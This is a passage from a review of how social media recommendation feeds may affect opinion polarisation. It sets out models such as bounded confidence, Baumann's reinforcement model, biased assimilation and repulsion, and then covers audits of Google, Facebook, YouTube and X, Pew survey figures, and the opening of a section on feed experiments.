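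Perra and Rocha also let the platform replace one in ten posts in every timeline with posts for A. Even when A started at 20%, almost everyone held it within 500 steps, whichever feed the platform used. When the platform replaced only one in twenty posts, A took longer to take over under the matched feed than under the random and newest-first feeds, because like-minded neighbourhoods shielded their members.

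Neither averaging nor copying sets any limit on whom people listen to. Bounded-confidence models do, since their agents respond only to opinions close enough to their own. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added a feed to such a model. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 1. The model picks an agent i at random and then a partner j with probability

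pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σₖ dᵢₖ^(−γ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their opinions and γ is the strength of the algorithmic bias. If the distance is at most ε, the tolerance, both adopt the average of their two opinions. Otherwise nothing happens. At γ = 0 all partners are equally likely. At γ = 1, a partner 0.05 away is six times as likely as one 0.3 away, and at γ = 1.6 about eighteen times as likely.

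Sîrbu and colleagues ran the model with 500 agents, 100 times per setting. They adjusted the cluster count for size, so two equal clusters count as 2, and a large cluster and a tiny one together count as little more than 1.

| Tolerance ε | Clusters without bias | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | 1 | Still 1, but much slower to form |
| 0.35 | 1 | A second cluster starts to appear at γ = 1.3 |
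| 0.32 | 1 | Close to 2 on average at γ = 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 2 | Rises towards 3 |

The bias lets agents with similar opinions converge before they interact with agents whose opinions are more distant. Once two clusters are further apart than ε, contact between them has no effect. A gap in the middle of the starting opinions makes a split even more likely.

Even where opinions eventually form a single cluster, this may take too long to matter. At ε = 0.4, the time to convergence grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so raising γ from 1 to 1.6 multiplied it by about 50.

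Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that the bias increases polarisation as well as fragmentation, because the average distance between opinions is larger than without it. But they also prove that the sum of all distances falls every time two agents influence each other, so opinions always end up closer together than they started. The biased feed only preserves disagreement that a neutral feed would have removed.

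Small populations split more easily here than large ones, probably because fewer random starting opinions leave larger gaps between neighbouring ones. Population size has the opposite effect with learning signals, so larger populations are not always harder to unite.

### Reinforcement: when agreement makes people more extreme

Under reinforcement, opinions can move outside the range in which they began. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, use the equation

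dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) · tanh(α xⱼ)

Agent i's opinion, xᵢ, can be any number. Its sign is the side the agent takes, and its size is the strength of the agent's conviction. The term −xᵢ pulls the agent back to neutral when nobody influences it. Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if agent j influences agent i at time t and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1, which caps the influence of extreme opinions. The parameter α is how controversial the topic is, and when it is large, even agents with mild opinions exert almost full influence.

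An agent's influence on a listener depends on the agent's own opinion, not on how far that opinion is from the listener's. With K = 3 and α = 3, an agent at +0.5 that hears one ally at +0.3 is pushed outward by about 2.1 and pulled inward by 0.5. If agents averaged their opinions instead, it would move inward, towards the milder ally.

Active agents choose whom to contact with the same formula that Sîrbu and colleagues use, so an exponent (β in the original, γ here) again sets how strongly contacts favour similar opinions. Baumann and colleagues point out that this exponent covers both people's own preferences and the effect of platform algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 agents, K = 3 and starting opinions between −1 and +1, three outcomes appeared:

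| Controversialness α | Preference for similar partners γ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | Consensus at neutral |
| 3 | 0 | Everyone becomes extreme on the same side |
| 3 | 3 | Two opposed, extreme camps |

A strong preference for similar partners does not prevent neutral consensus on an uncontroversial topic. On a controversial topic, people become extreme with or without a like-minded feed, and the preference determines whether they all move to one side or split between the two.

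The boundary between neutral consensus and extremity follows from a short calculation. Each active agent contacts m others and influences them, and each of them influences the agent in return with probability r. If ⟨a⟩ is the average probability of being active, (1 + r)m⟨a⟩ people influence an agent at a time, on average. Near neutral, tanh(αx) is almost equal to αx. If everyone shares a small opinion x, social influence therefore pushes it outward at a rate of (1 + r)m⟨a⟩Kαx, while the first term pulls it back at a rate of x. The outward push wins when α exceeds

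α_c = 1 / [(1 + r) K m ⟨a⟩]

The formula gives α_c ≈ 0.54 at K = 3 for the values used in the simulations (m = 10, r = 0.5, and a mean activity of about 0.041). It ignores the preference for similar partners but still predicts the boundary well when that preference is moderate.

One of the two camps eventually wins over the other, but the average time until this happens grows at least exponentially with γ, and for strong preferences it is too long to simulate. Baumann and colleagues explain that the camps last so long because they hardly communicate.

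They compared the model with Twitter data on debates about abortion (4,130 users), Obamacare (4,828) and gun control (1,838). They estimated each user's political leaning from the news outlets the user linked to, and took the social network from who followed whom. The data and the model share three patterns: opinions form two peaks, people mostly follow others with similar opinions, and the most active users hold the most extreme views.

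The link between activity and extremity is the most informative of the three because the model does not build it in directly. It arises because active agents contact more people and so receive more influence in return. When everyone is on one side, an agent with activity a settles at an opinion of about Km(ra + ⟨a⟩). For K = 3, this opinion is 1.4 for an agent active in 1% of steps and 8.7 for one active in half of them.

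Even so, the match is only qualitative. Baumann and colleagues set reciprocity close to its value in the data, but chose the strength of influence, controversialness and preference for similar partners to suit the comparison. They measured activity as the share of a user's tweets that linked to outlets of known leaning, so this measure partly reflects interest in partisan news. All three topics were known to be divisive, and each data set covers about a week, which is too short to show anyone becoming more extreme. The exponent γ combines the effects of people's choices and the platform's, so we could not tell how much the feed contributed even if the match were perfect.

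### Why a preference for similar contacts is not enough

Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people, and a feed of like-minded people strengthens it. Homophily alone cannot polarise agents who average their opinions with others', so Dandekar and colleagues added biased assimilation, the habit of accepting evidence that confirms one's view while examining contrary evidence critically. They took the idea from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which people on opposite sides of an issue became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence.

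Opinions in their model run from 0 to 1. Let s be the average opinion among an agent's contacts. If the agent gives no separate weight to its own opinion, the rule is

x(t+1) = x^b · s / [x^b · s + (1 − x)^b · (1 − s)]

where b is the strength of the bias. At b = 0 this is ordinary averaging. At larger b, the agent's current opinion x inflates the support it sees for its own side.

Suppose two equal camps hold opinions of 0.6 and 0.4, and their members hear their own side 90% of the time. For a member of the first camp, s is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Without bias, the member moves towards the centre, to 0.58, but at b = 1 the same posts move the member away from it, to 0.67.

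Dandekar and colleagues proved what happens in the long run when the two camps start on opposite sides of 0.5. In terms of the own-side share h, which must be above 0.5, the result is:

- If b is below 2(1 − h), everyone ends up at 0.5.
- If b is between 2(1 − h) and 1, the camps settle at two different opinions short of the extremes.
- If b is 1 or more, the camps go to 0 and 1.

Neither homophily nor a bias below 1 is enough on its own to cause lasting disagreement. The bias must exceed the threshold 2(1 − h), which is close to 1 when mixing is nearly even. The feed decides between agreement and disagreement only in populations with an intermediate bias. At b = 0.3, for example, everyone eventually agrees if h is 0.7, but if h is 0.9 the camps settle at about 0.89 and 0.11. If people are strongly biased, even a slightly uneven feed leads to extreme opinions, and making it more one-sided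 does not change the final result.

Near the threshold, small changes in a feed have large effects. With b = 0.3, the threshold is h = 0.85. At h = 0.84 the camps eventually agree, and at h = 0.86 they settle at about 0.70 and 0.30. In *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, Keijzer and Mäs (2022) use this kind of non-linearity to argue that an algorithm could matter even if it adds only a little to the homophily that people create for themselves. Whether it does depends on how close a real population is to a threshold, which nobody can infer from the size of the algorithm's contribution.

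A strong enough confirmation bias can polarise people even without a feed that selects like-minded people. Banisch and Wessels (2024), in *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias*, studied agents who exchange arguments with randomly chosen partners. An agent's opinion is the number of arguments it believes in favour minus the number against, rescaled to between −1 and +1. The agent accepts a new argument with a probability above one half if the argument supports its current opinion and below one half otherwise, and a parameter β sets the strength of this bias.

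With no bias (β = 0), everyone becomes moderate. A small bias leads to consensus at one extreme, and a larger one to two camps. The critical value of β for polarisation depends considerably on how much detail the model includes. In a simplified version with two groups, the polarised state first exists at β = 2 and becomes stable at about 2.6. In simulations, the transition occurs at around 3 in a reduced model and between 4 and 5 in the full one, where two camps can last a long time before collapsing into consensus at one extreme.

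Banisch and Wessels's equations can also describe groups that hear mostly from themselves. If each group hears the other side only 10% of the time, the equations show polarisation becoming stable at about β = 0.6 instead of 2.6. In this model too, a like-minded feed reduces the bias needed for polarisation.

Dandekar and colleagues also asked whether recommendation algorithms polarise people who are not biased. In their example, people own red and blue books, and a person's opinion is the share of red ones. All three algorithms they studied find books by following links from a person to a book, then to another owner of that book, and on to something else this owner has. They differ in how they choose from the results:

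- One follows a single random path and recommends the book at its end.
- Another picks a random book the person owns and recommends the one most closely linked to it.
- The third follows a great many paths from the person and recommends the book that turns up most often.

The algorithm that starts from one of a person's own books recommends a red book 60% of the time to someone whose collection is 60% red. If they accept red and blue equally often, their collection stays at 60% red. If they are biased, accepting red with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.4, 69% of the books they accept are red, and their collection drifts towards red. The algorithm that follows a single path also polarises only biased people.

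The algorithm that recommends the most frequent result polarises everyone, because when 60% of results are red, it recommends red every time. Bellina and colleagues found the same distinction in their collaborative-filtering model, where reinforcement locked users in only if it was stronger than proportional. An algorithm of this kind can therefore polarise people without the bias that Dandekar and colleagues otherwise had to assume in them.

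### Repulsion: when hiding disagreement helps

If disagreement drives people apart, a feed that hides it can reduce polarisation. Mäs and Bischofberger (2015) contrast this possibility with the usual warning that personalisation increases polarisation in *Will the personalization of online social networks foster opinion polarization?* Baumann and colleagues cite the paper as finding that repulsion combined with homophily lowers polarisation. Starnini and colleagues conclude from it more broadly that the effect of personalisation depends jointly on the type of algorithm and on how people change their opinions.

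Keijzer and Mäs explain how extreme opinions can become more moderate in what they call rejection models, where agents move towards similar agents and away from very different ones. With strong personalisation, agents at the extremes rarely meet their opponents. They mostly meet agents who are similar but slightly less extreme, and these contacts gradually draw them towards the centre.

Suppose five people hold opinions of −0.6, −0.3, 0, +0.3 and +0.6, and follow the repulsion rule from the first example. If everyone reads everyone else equally often, the person at −0.6 is drawn inward only by the person at −0.3, with a pull proportional to the 0.3 distance between them. The other three are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 away, and push outward with a combined strength of 2.7. The four people who are not neutral end up at the ends of the scale, two on each side. The fifth stays in the middle only because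 the pushes from both sides cancel exactly.

If the feed now hides every post more than 0.5 from the reader's own opinion, nobody reads posts that would push their opinion away any more. The people at ±0.6 move towards those at ±0.3, who still hear the person in the middle, and all five converge to 0.

This result depends on some people holding opinions between the two camps. Camps at +0.3 and −0.3 with nobody between them would stay where they are, as in the first table. A feed that hides opponents can therefore prevent polarisation early on, but it cannot reunite camps that have no moderates left.

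The argument also assumes that personalisation hides disagreement. De Pasquale and colleagues pointed out that people engage with material that offends them, so a feed built for engagement might show more of it. According to Keijzer and Mäs, hostile exchanges may intensify when a challenging post reaches someone who mostly hears from allies. People may also express more extreme views than they hold to gain credibility among like-minded contacts. A feed that hid most opposing posts but showed the most provocative ones could combine frequent reinforcement with occasional strong repulsion.

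If repulsion is common, some remedies for filter bubbles could backfire. IAST's *Should we burst our filter bubbles?* warns that projects such as MyCountryTalks, which match people with opposing political views for conversation, may widen divisions. The warning depends on the same assumption of repulsion as the model. However, the volunteers in these projects talk face to face and may respond quite differently from people who come across an opponent's post in a feed.

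Sîrbu and colleagues acknowledge that repulsion could reverse their result, because a feed that brings similar people together would then prevent encounters that push opinions further apart. Under the bounded-confidence rule, a distant opinion has no effect, which lies between attraction and repulsion. Keijzer and Mäs consider the evidence on how people respond online inconclusive, and suspect that real behaviour mixes reinforcement with repulsion.

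### Assumptions that change the size of the effect

Changing how a model's agents respond to disagreement can reverse the effect of a like-minded feed. The other assumptions that Keijzer and Mäs examine mostly change the size of the effect. One is how many people receive a message at once. In many models agents talk in pairs, whereas a post on a social network reaches all of its author's followers.

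To test this, they used political scientist Robert Axelrod's model, in which agents have several cultural traits, such as tastes or beliefs, and copy traits more readily from agents who already share some of theirs. They placed 100 agents on a grid with eight neighbours each, gave them five features with 15 possible traits each, and ran every setting 200 times. Groups with nothing in common were more frequent when agents broadcast to all their neighbours than when they spoke to one at a time. Stronger personalisation widened this difference until the population was so divided that it could hardly split further.

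Suppose a user posts an opinion, and two of their three followers are similar enough to the user to adopt it. Those two become more like the user and each other, and both may lose what they had in common with the third follower. In a one-to-one conversation, only one of them would have changed, and the third follower could still have persuaded that person to change back. Because a post changes both at once, it can leave the third follower isolated.

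In these models, the effect of personalisation also depends on the assumed shape of the network. Keijzer and Mäs represented stronger personalisation by a lower tolerance in a bounded-confidence model with 120 agents and ten contacts each. Lowering the tolerance produced more clusters of opinion, and the increase was largest in networks where an agent's contacts also knew each other. In such networks, many of a cluster's ties connect people already in it, so fewer ties can bring in new members. A recommender that suggests friends of friends could therefore strengthen the feed's effect by making the network more closely knit.

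The number of people in each interaction also matters. Starnini and colleagues describe a general model of algorithmic bias in which interactions in pairs tended to amplify polarisation, while those in groups favoured the coexistence of opinions. Because all these models use different rules and measures of disagreement, they do not show which factor matters most.

### Separation before polarisation

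In most of these models, the social network is fixed or agents choose new partners at every step. On a real platform, people keep following the same accounts until they change whom they follow, so the network and opinions evolve together. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen asked whether the network or opinions change first in *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026).

Each of the model's 500 users follows about 15 others and also sees ten recommended posts. Users ignore posts more than 0.45 away from their own opinion, on a scale from −1 to +1, and move part of the way towards the average of the rest. The influence rate sets how far they move. With a probability called the rewiring rate, they also unfollow someone whose post was too distant and follow someone whose recommended post was close enough. The recommended posts are either random, from accounts that share many contacts with the user, or closest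 to the user's opinion.

Whether opinions split or the network separates first depends mainly on whether influence or rewiring is faster. With random recommendations and a rewiring rate of 0.025, opinions split into camps before the network separated when the influence rate was 0.05. When the influence rate was 0.005, users sorted themselves into like-minded groups before their opinions moved far. When the two rates were similar, recommendations based on opinion made the network more likely to separate first. In some cases where influence was much faster than rewiring, they made this less likely.

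Separation did not always lead to polarisation. Runs in which the network separated first almost always ended in consensus if users never reposted other people's posts. With reposting, a substantial share of these runs ended in lasting camps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reposts preserve small groups that would otherwise have merged. In these runs, reposting also made users replace contacts 34% more often, because a user may follow someone with similar views who then reposts something too far from the user's own.

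A network that has already separated may therefore be heading towards either outcome. Repeated measurements of both ties and opinions could show which, whereas a single snapshot of who follows whom cannot. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for studying society with the methods of physics, calls for measuring opinions, identity, network structure and exposure to content together. It also cites work in which even well-meant recommendations may fail to prevent fragmentation when people keep replacing their contacts with more similar ones.

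Zhao and colleagues propose changing the recommender as a debate develops. Early on, it would recommend posts close to users' opinions and make reposts less visible. Later, when the network has begun to harden, it would recommend accounts that share contacts with the user. The proposal relies on a model in which nobody is repelled by another person's opinion and agreement makes nobody more extreme. Zhao and colleagues note that a platform would first have to calibrate their measures with real data.

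*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models content creators who adapt their posts to their audience. When the recommender only matches posts to each user's opinion, these creators form clusters. The alternative recommender also takes account of people up to d steps away in the user's social network. A larger d reduces the clustering but lowers satisfaction, which the model defines by how close the posts are to the user's opinion.

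The users in this model follow a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule and move towards what they see, so a wider range of posts tends to bring them together. If distant opinions repelled them, the same recommender could push them apart.

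## How much feeds differ between people in practice

Modellers choose the signal spread σ and the outside weight w, but for real feeds both have to be estimated. Researchers have often measured how much feeds differ, usually as the gap between the average feeds of two political groups. This gap corresponds to D in the two-group model with fixed signals. If the groups are equal in size and everyone within a group sees the same thing, σ is half of D. Differences within the groups make σ larger. The outside weight is much harder to estimate, and the best available figures come from surveys asking people where they get their news.

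### How an audit works

In an audit, researchers record what a service shows to different users and compare the records. Some recruit volunteers who answer a survey about their politics and install a browser extension. The extension saves the posts or search results that appear on their screens as they browse as usual, and the researchers score these for political leaning. The records show what appeared on real people's screens, but they come only from people who agree to take part. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues point out in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) that such panels cover phones poorly.

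Researchers can also set up automated accounts, give each a political identity by having it follow certain politicians or watch certain videos, and collect the service's recommendations. Because they control everything the accounts do, they can trace differences in recommendations to differences in behaviour. The weakness is that a program that follows only fourteen political accounts does not behave much like a person.

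A platform's own records provide the most complete evidence. For each user, they contain the inventory (all the posts the feed could have shown), the posts it did show, and the posts the user clicked on. Researchers can use these records to separate the algorithm's choice of which posts to show from the user's choice of which to click. Outside researchers can rarely get them without the company's cooperation.

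### Search results barely differ

Pariser's warning about filter bubbles covered search engines as well as social feeds. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, using a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They scored news sites from −1 (only Democrats share the site on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans do) and compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats.

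| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they clicked on in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites they visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in search results is about as large as the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. These small gaps largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for demographics and search terms. People's clicks and visits were more partisan than the results Google gave them. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of results during the 2020 election, similarly calls fears of filter bubbles in search overstated and notes that search engines can widen the range of sources people use.

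The search records cover only 276 volunteers in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The scores also apply to whole websites, so two people who get different articles from the same site count as having seen the same thing. A dispute about Facebook shows why this distinction matters.

### Facebook's ranking and its users' choices

Facebook's own researchers ran the first large study of exposure on the platform. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic used six months of data on 10.1 million American users who had declared a political affiliation. They compared the news that users' friends shared, the news that appeared in users' feeds, and the news users clicked on. Friend networks and clicks filtered out more opposing news than Facebook's ranking of the feed did.

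Solomon Messing, one of the three, recounted the criticism in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). The study concluded that individual choices mattered more than algorithms, but it ignored Facebook's friend recommendations, which help determine whose posts are in the inventory. It also left out posts from pages and groups.

In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) analysed aggregated data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election. They used a segregation index that is 0 if conservatives and liberals see the same sources and 1 if they have none in common. They reported that segregation was high among the posts users could have seen, higher among those they saw, and higher still among those they engaged with.

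Messing disputes the rise in segregation from inventory to feed because it appears only when the index treats each website as a single source. For example, if a site carries two stories, and conservatives see only one and liberals only the other, the index is 0 when scored by website, because the site's audience is perfectly mixed, but 1 when scored by story. When González-Bailón and colleagues scored individual stories, segregation was much higher overall but, on average, the same before and after ranking. It rose slightly for links shared by users and pages and fell for links shared in groups.

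Messing used to work at Facebook and was defending his own earlier result, so he is not neutral. But scoring by story is clearly better for this purpose, and he notes that the 2023 paper warns that website scores understate segregation. The same warning applies to Robertson and colleagues' search results, so the true gaps could be wider than those in the table.

On Facebook in 2020, the inventory of political news was already highly segregated, and ranking added little to that. David Lazer, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News that much of the segregation came from pages and groups, more than from sharing between individual users. Users decide which pages and groups to follow, but Facebook also recommends them, and the data cannot separate the effect of those recommendations from choices users would have made anyway. These studies therefore count some algorithmic influence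 as user choice.

On Messing's reading, ranking made the average feed more liberal than the inventory it was drawn from, for both conservatives and liberals. In the averaging models, a shared shift would not drive opinions apart.

### Real viewers and automated accounts on YouTube

The main worry about YouTube was that its recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained automated accounts on videos of a single political leaning and then followed the recommendations. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right-wing accounts. These shifts were tiny, but the two kinds of account were receiving videos more than 1.5 points apart on average, so the signal gap between people who watched only the left and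 people who watched only the right would be very large.

Few people watch like that, and such an audit cannot show what a real viewer would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, dealt with both problems by using the recorded histories of real people. Each trial had four automated accounts:

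1. All four watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One account went on to watch that person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three clicked only on recommendations. They chose the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

The researchers did this for 125 histories. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels, who made up only about 1% of all histories. For centrist viewers, it made little difference whether an account followed the person's choices or the recommendations. For far-right viewers, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen. Every ten additional far-right videos among the first 60 widened this difference by 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale where the standard deviation across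 videos is 0.08.

A recommender that returns a milder version of someone's history resembles the weak reinforcement in Bellina and colleagues' model, under which early preferences fade. In the voter model, by contrast, the learning signal becomes more one-sided than the agent. When YouTube accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, however long the earlier history had been. A few remained on the homepage after 90 videos.

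The comparison doesn't fully separate the algorithm's effect from viewers' preferences, because real viewers had found some of their videos through recommendations. The viewing histories come from desktop computers, the political scores apply to whole channels, and the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce "borderline" content, so these results don't rule out a stronger effect before then.

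Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern among 1,181 real users tracked in 2020, reported in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

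### X recommends like-minded strangers

Unlike the Facebook feed in the earlier studies, X's feed draws heavily on accounts the user does not follow. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 automated accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US election and collected 9.8 million posts. Left-leaning accounts followed ten news outlets and four Democratic politicians or party accounts, and right-leaning accounts did the same on the Republican side. Balanced accounts followed some of each, and neutral accounts followed nobody.

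More than half of the posts in the partisan accounts' feeds came from strangers, and these strangers mostly shared the account's politics. Ye and colleagues measured how often an author appeared per 1,000 posts, with more weight on posts near the top, and compared partisan accounts with balanced ones:

amplification = (appearances in partisan feeds + 1) / (appearances in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

The most strongly amplified authors scored above 50%. The score understates the change for authors who appear rarely, because it adds one to both of the rates it compares. An author whose appearances double from one per 1,000 posts to two scores only 50%.

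The same few popular authors took up much of the feed in every group, which narrows the signal spread. The neutral accounts, which had given X no political information, saw more of right-leaning authors than left-leaning ones: among the 50 most prominent authors, the right-leaning accounted for 35% of exposure and the left-leaning for 22%. Gauthier and colleagues' study of X also found that the algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026). Another audit, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), found that TikTok also favoured Republican content.

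Averages of this kind can mislead when a few posts get most of the views. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites an analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza in which the mean number of views was nearly five times higher for pro-Palestinian videos, although the median was lower.

Ye and colleagues did not let their audit accounts on X like, share or answer posts, to avoid feedback loops that would make the accounts hard to compare. The audit therefore could not detect anything the algorithm learns from a user's reactions.

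### Posts that clash with a user's values

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (*PNAS*, August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected their "Following" and "For You" feeds. The "Following" feed served as the inventory of posts from followed accounts that the algorithm could promote. The researchers used a language model trained on human ratings to identify the values each post expressed, then estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to promote one of these posts.

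They then compared how each person ranked the values with how strongly the algorithm promoted them. A rank correlation of +1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. They made the same comparison for the inventory and for what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours.

| A person's own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
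|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they like | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts they repost | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the algorithm tends to pick the posts from those accounts that fit those values less well. The average correlation for promoted posts was −0.15. A replication gave −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats but close to zero for Republicans.

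Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded were replies, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction counted as much as a like, replies would make up about two thirds of the total weight. A user who argues with a post they dislike would then get more similar posts and argue again.

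The direct evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those reactions, roughly 65, were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A simpler possibility is that the algorithm has a bias shared across users, rather than one personalised to each. The estimates of what it promotes come from regressions that pool users, and they show a general tilt towards posts about tradition, conformity and security and away from posts about caring and concern for others. That tilt could clash with many people's values, and with Democrats' more than Republicans', without any feed having learned what provokes its particular user.

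Better support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to a 404 Media article (2026), he said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed, and that X knew angry replies brought people more of it. He said that X had since greatly increased the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The *PNAS* data are from 2024, so they can't confirm this improvement.

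Epstein and colleagues measured neither anger nor political opinions, although news coverage described their finding as one about anger; Stanford's summary (2026) is titled *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*. They also studied only posts from followed accounts, which leaves out the posts from strangers that make up half of the feed. An earlier audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did measure anger. It compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the ranked feed amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other side. The political posts that the algorithm picked tended to be angrier, and users were less likely to want them.

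These results seem to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found that X amplifies posts from users' political allies. But they looked at posts from strangers, scored politics rather than values, and used accounts that never replied to anyone. Both findings could be right if X shows an account that only follows partisans more posts like theirs, but also shows arguments to people who argue with others.

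### Why a provocation is not an echo

In the voter model with learning signals, when c is above 1, the signal is more likely to match the opinion an agent has expressed most often. A feed that learns from angry replies does the reverse, showing more yes content to a user who says no. The same formula covers this case when c is below 1. At c = 1/2, an agent that has said yes three more times than no gets a yes signal with probability (1/8)/(1 + 1/8) = 1/9. At c = 2, the probability would be 8/9.

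The effect of such a feed on opinions depends on how people respond to it. If agents copied the signal, as they do in the model, it would keep pulling each of them away from its own habits, and lasting camps could not form. But people probably don't often adopt an opinion because it has infuriated them. If they adopt the opposite opinion instead, the two reversals cancel. At c = 1/2, the agent then says yes with probability 8/9, the same as if it copied an ordinary learning signal at c = 2. Camps would form just as they do with the ordinary signal, although people would be reading mostly opponents instead of mostly allies.

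A small signal gap between Democrats and Republicans is therefore reassuring only if people don't move away from the views they read. Exposure data can't show whether they do, so a feed full of posts from political opponents would look diverse in an audit even if it drove its readers apart.

In Epstein and colleagues' data, the posts people liked and reposted and the accounts they followed matched their values. The average user therefore probably gets a mixed feed, in which most posts fit their values but provocative ones are moved towards the top. No single value of c describes such a feed, which is closer to the mixture of reinforcement and repulsion that Keijzer and Mäs suspect.

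### How much weight feeds get

In an August 2026 survey of 5,166 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), 59% said they get news from social media at least sometimes. Facebook (40%) and YouTube (34%) were the most common platforms for regularly getting news, followed by Instagram (23%) and TikTok (20%). Only 10% regularly get news on X, the platform that many of the most detailed audits examine.

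Another Pew survey allows a comparison with other sources. *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* gives answers from December 2025 to the question of where people go first for more information about breaking news:

| First source | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Preferred news organisation | 36% |
| Search engine | 28% |
| Social media | 19% |
| Friends, family or acquaintances | 5% |

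The value of w estimated from this table depends on which sources are counted. Social media's share of all answers is 0.19. Its share of the combined answers for social media and friends and family is 19/24, or 0.79. If news organisations and search engines also count as outside information, w is 83/88, or 0.94. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the critical size is about 14,000 people at w = 0.19 and fewer than three at w = 0.79.

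None of these figures measures how much a source influences people's opinions. Conversation is a minor source of breaking news, but it may still have a large effect on what people think. For example, someone may read the facts of an earthquake on a news site but take their view of the government's response from a colleague.

Most of what a feed contains is not political either. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and classified posts from a sample of those pages and groups. About 18% of the posts were political, and the share was much higher for people over 55 than for those under 25. These are posts that users could have seen, and Facebook's ranking may have shown them a different mix. Kellogg Insight describes an experiment around the 2024 US election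 in which, after the vote, feeds ranked by engagement contained 57.3% more political posts than chronological feeds. If only 18% of a weight of 0.19 concerned politics, w would be about 0.034 and the critical size nearly 600 million. The US population can therefore be above or below the critical size under different reasonable readings of the same surveys.

The survey answers are unreliable. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* explains that people overreport how much news they follow because following the news is respectable, and that they struggle to remember where they saw a story online. Surveys also count a friend's post as social media, although in the models it is part of the influence of other people, Pᵢ.

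The value of w probably differs between people. According to YouGov, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users of social media prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. So the people who use feeds the most are also the most willing to let an algorithm choose what they see.

A direct estimate of w would require changing what people see and measuring how far their opinions follow.

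## Experiments that change people's feeds

In a randomised trial, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers and leave the others' feeds alone. If the two groups later answer the same questions differently, and the gap is too large to be chance, the change in the feed must have caused it.

Some trials measure opinions, meaning people's positions on issues, and some measure partisanship, meaning the party people identify with. Most also measure affective polarisation, the dislike of the other side. A feed can affect one of these without affecting the others.

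### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known trials ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on them with outside academics, and the first results appeared in July 2023.

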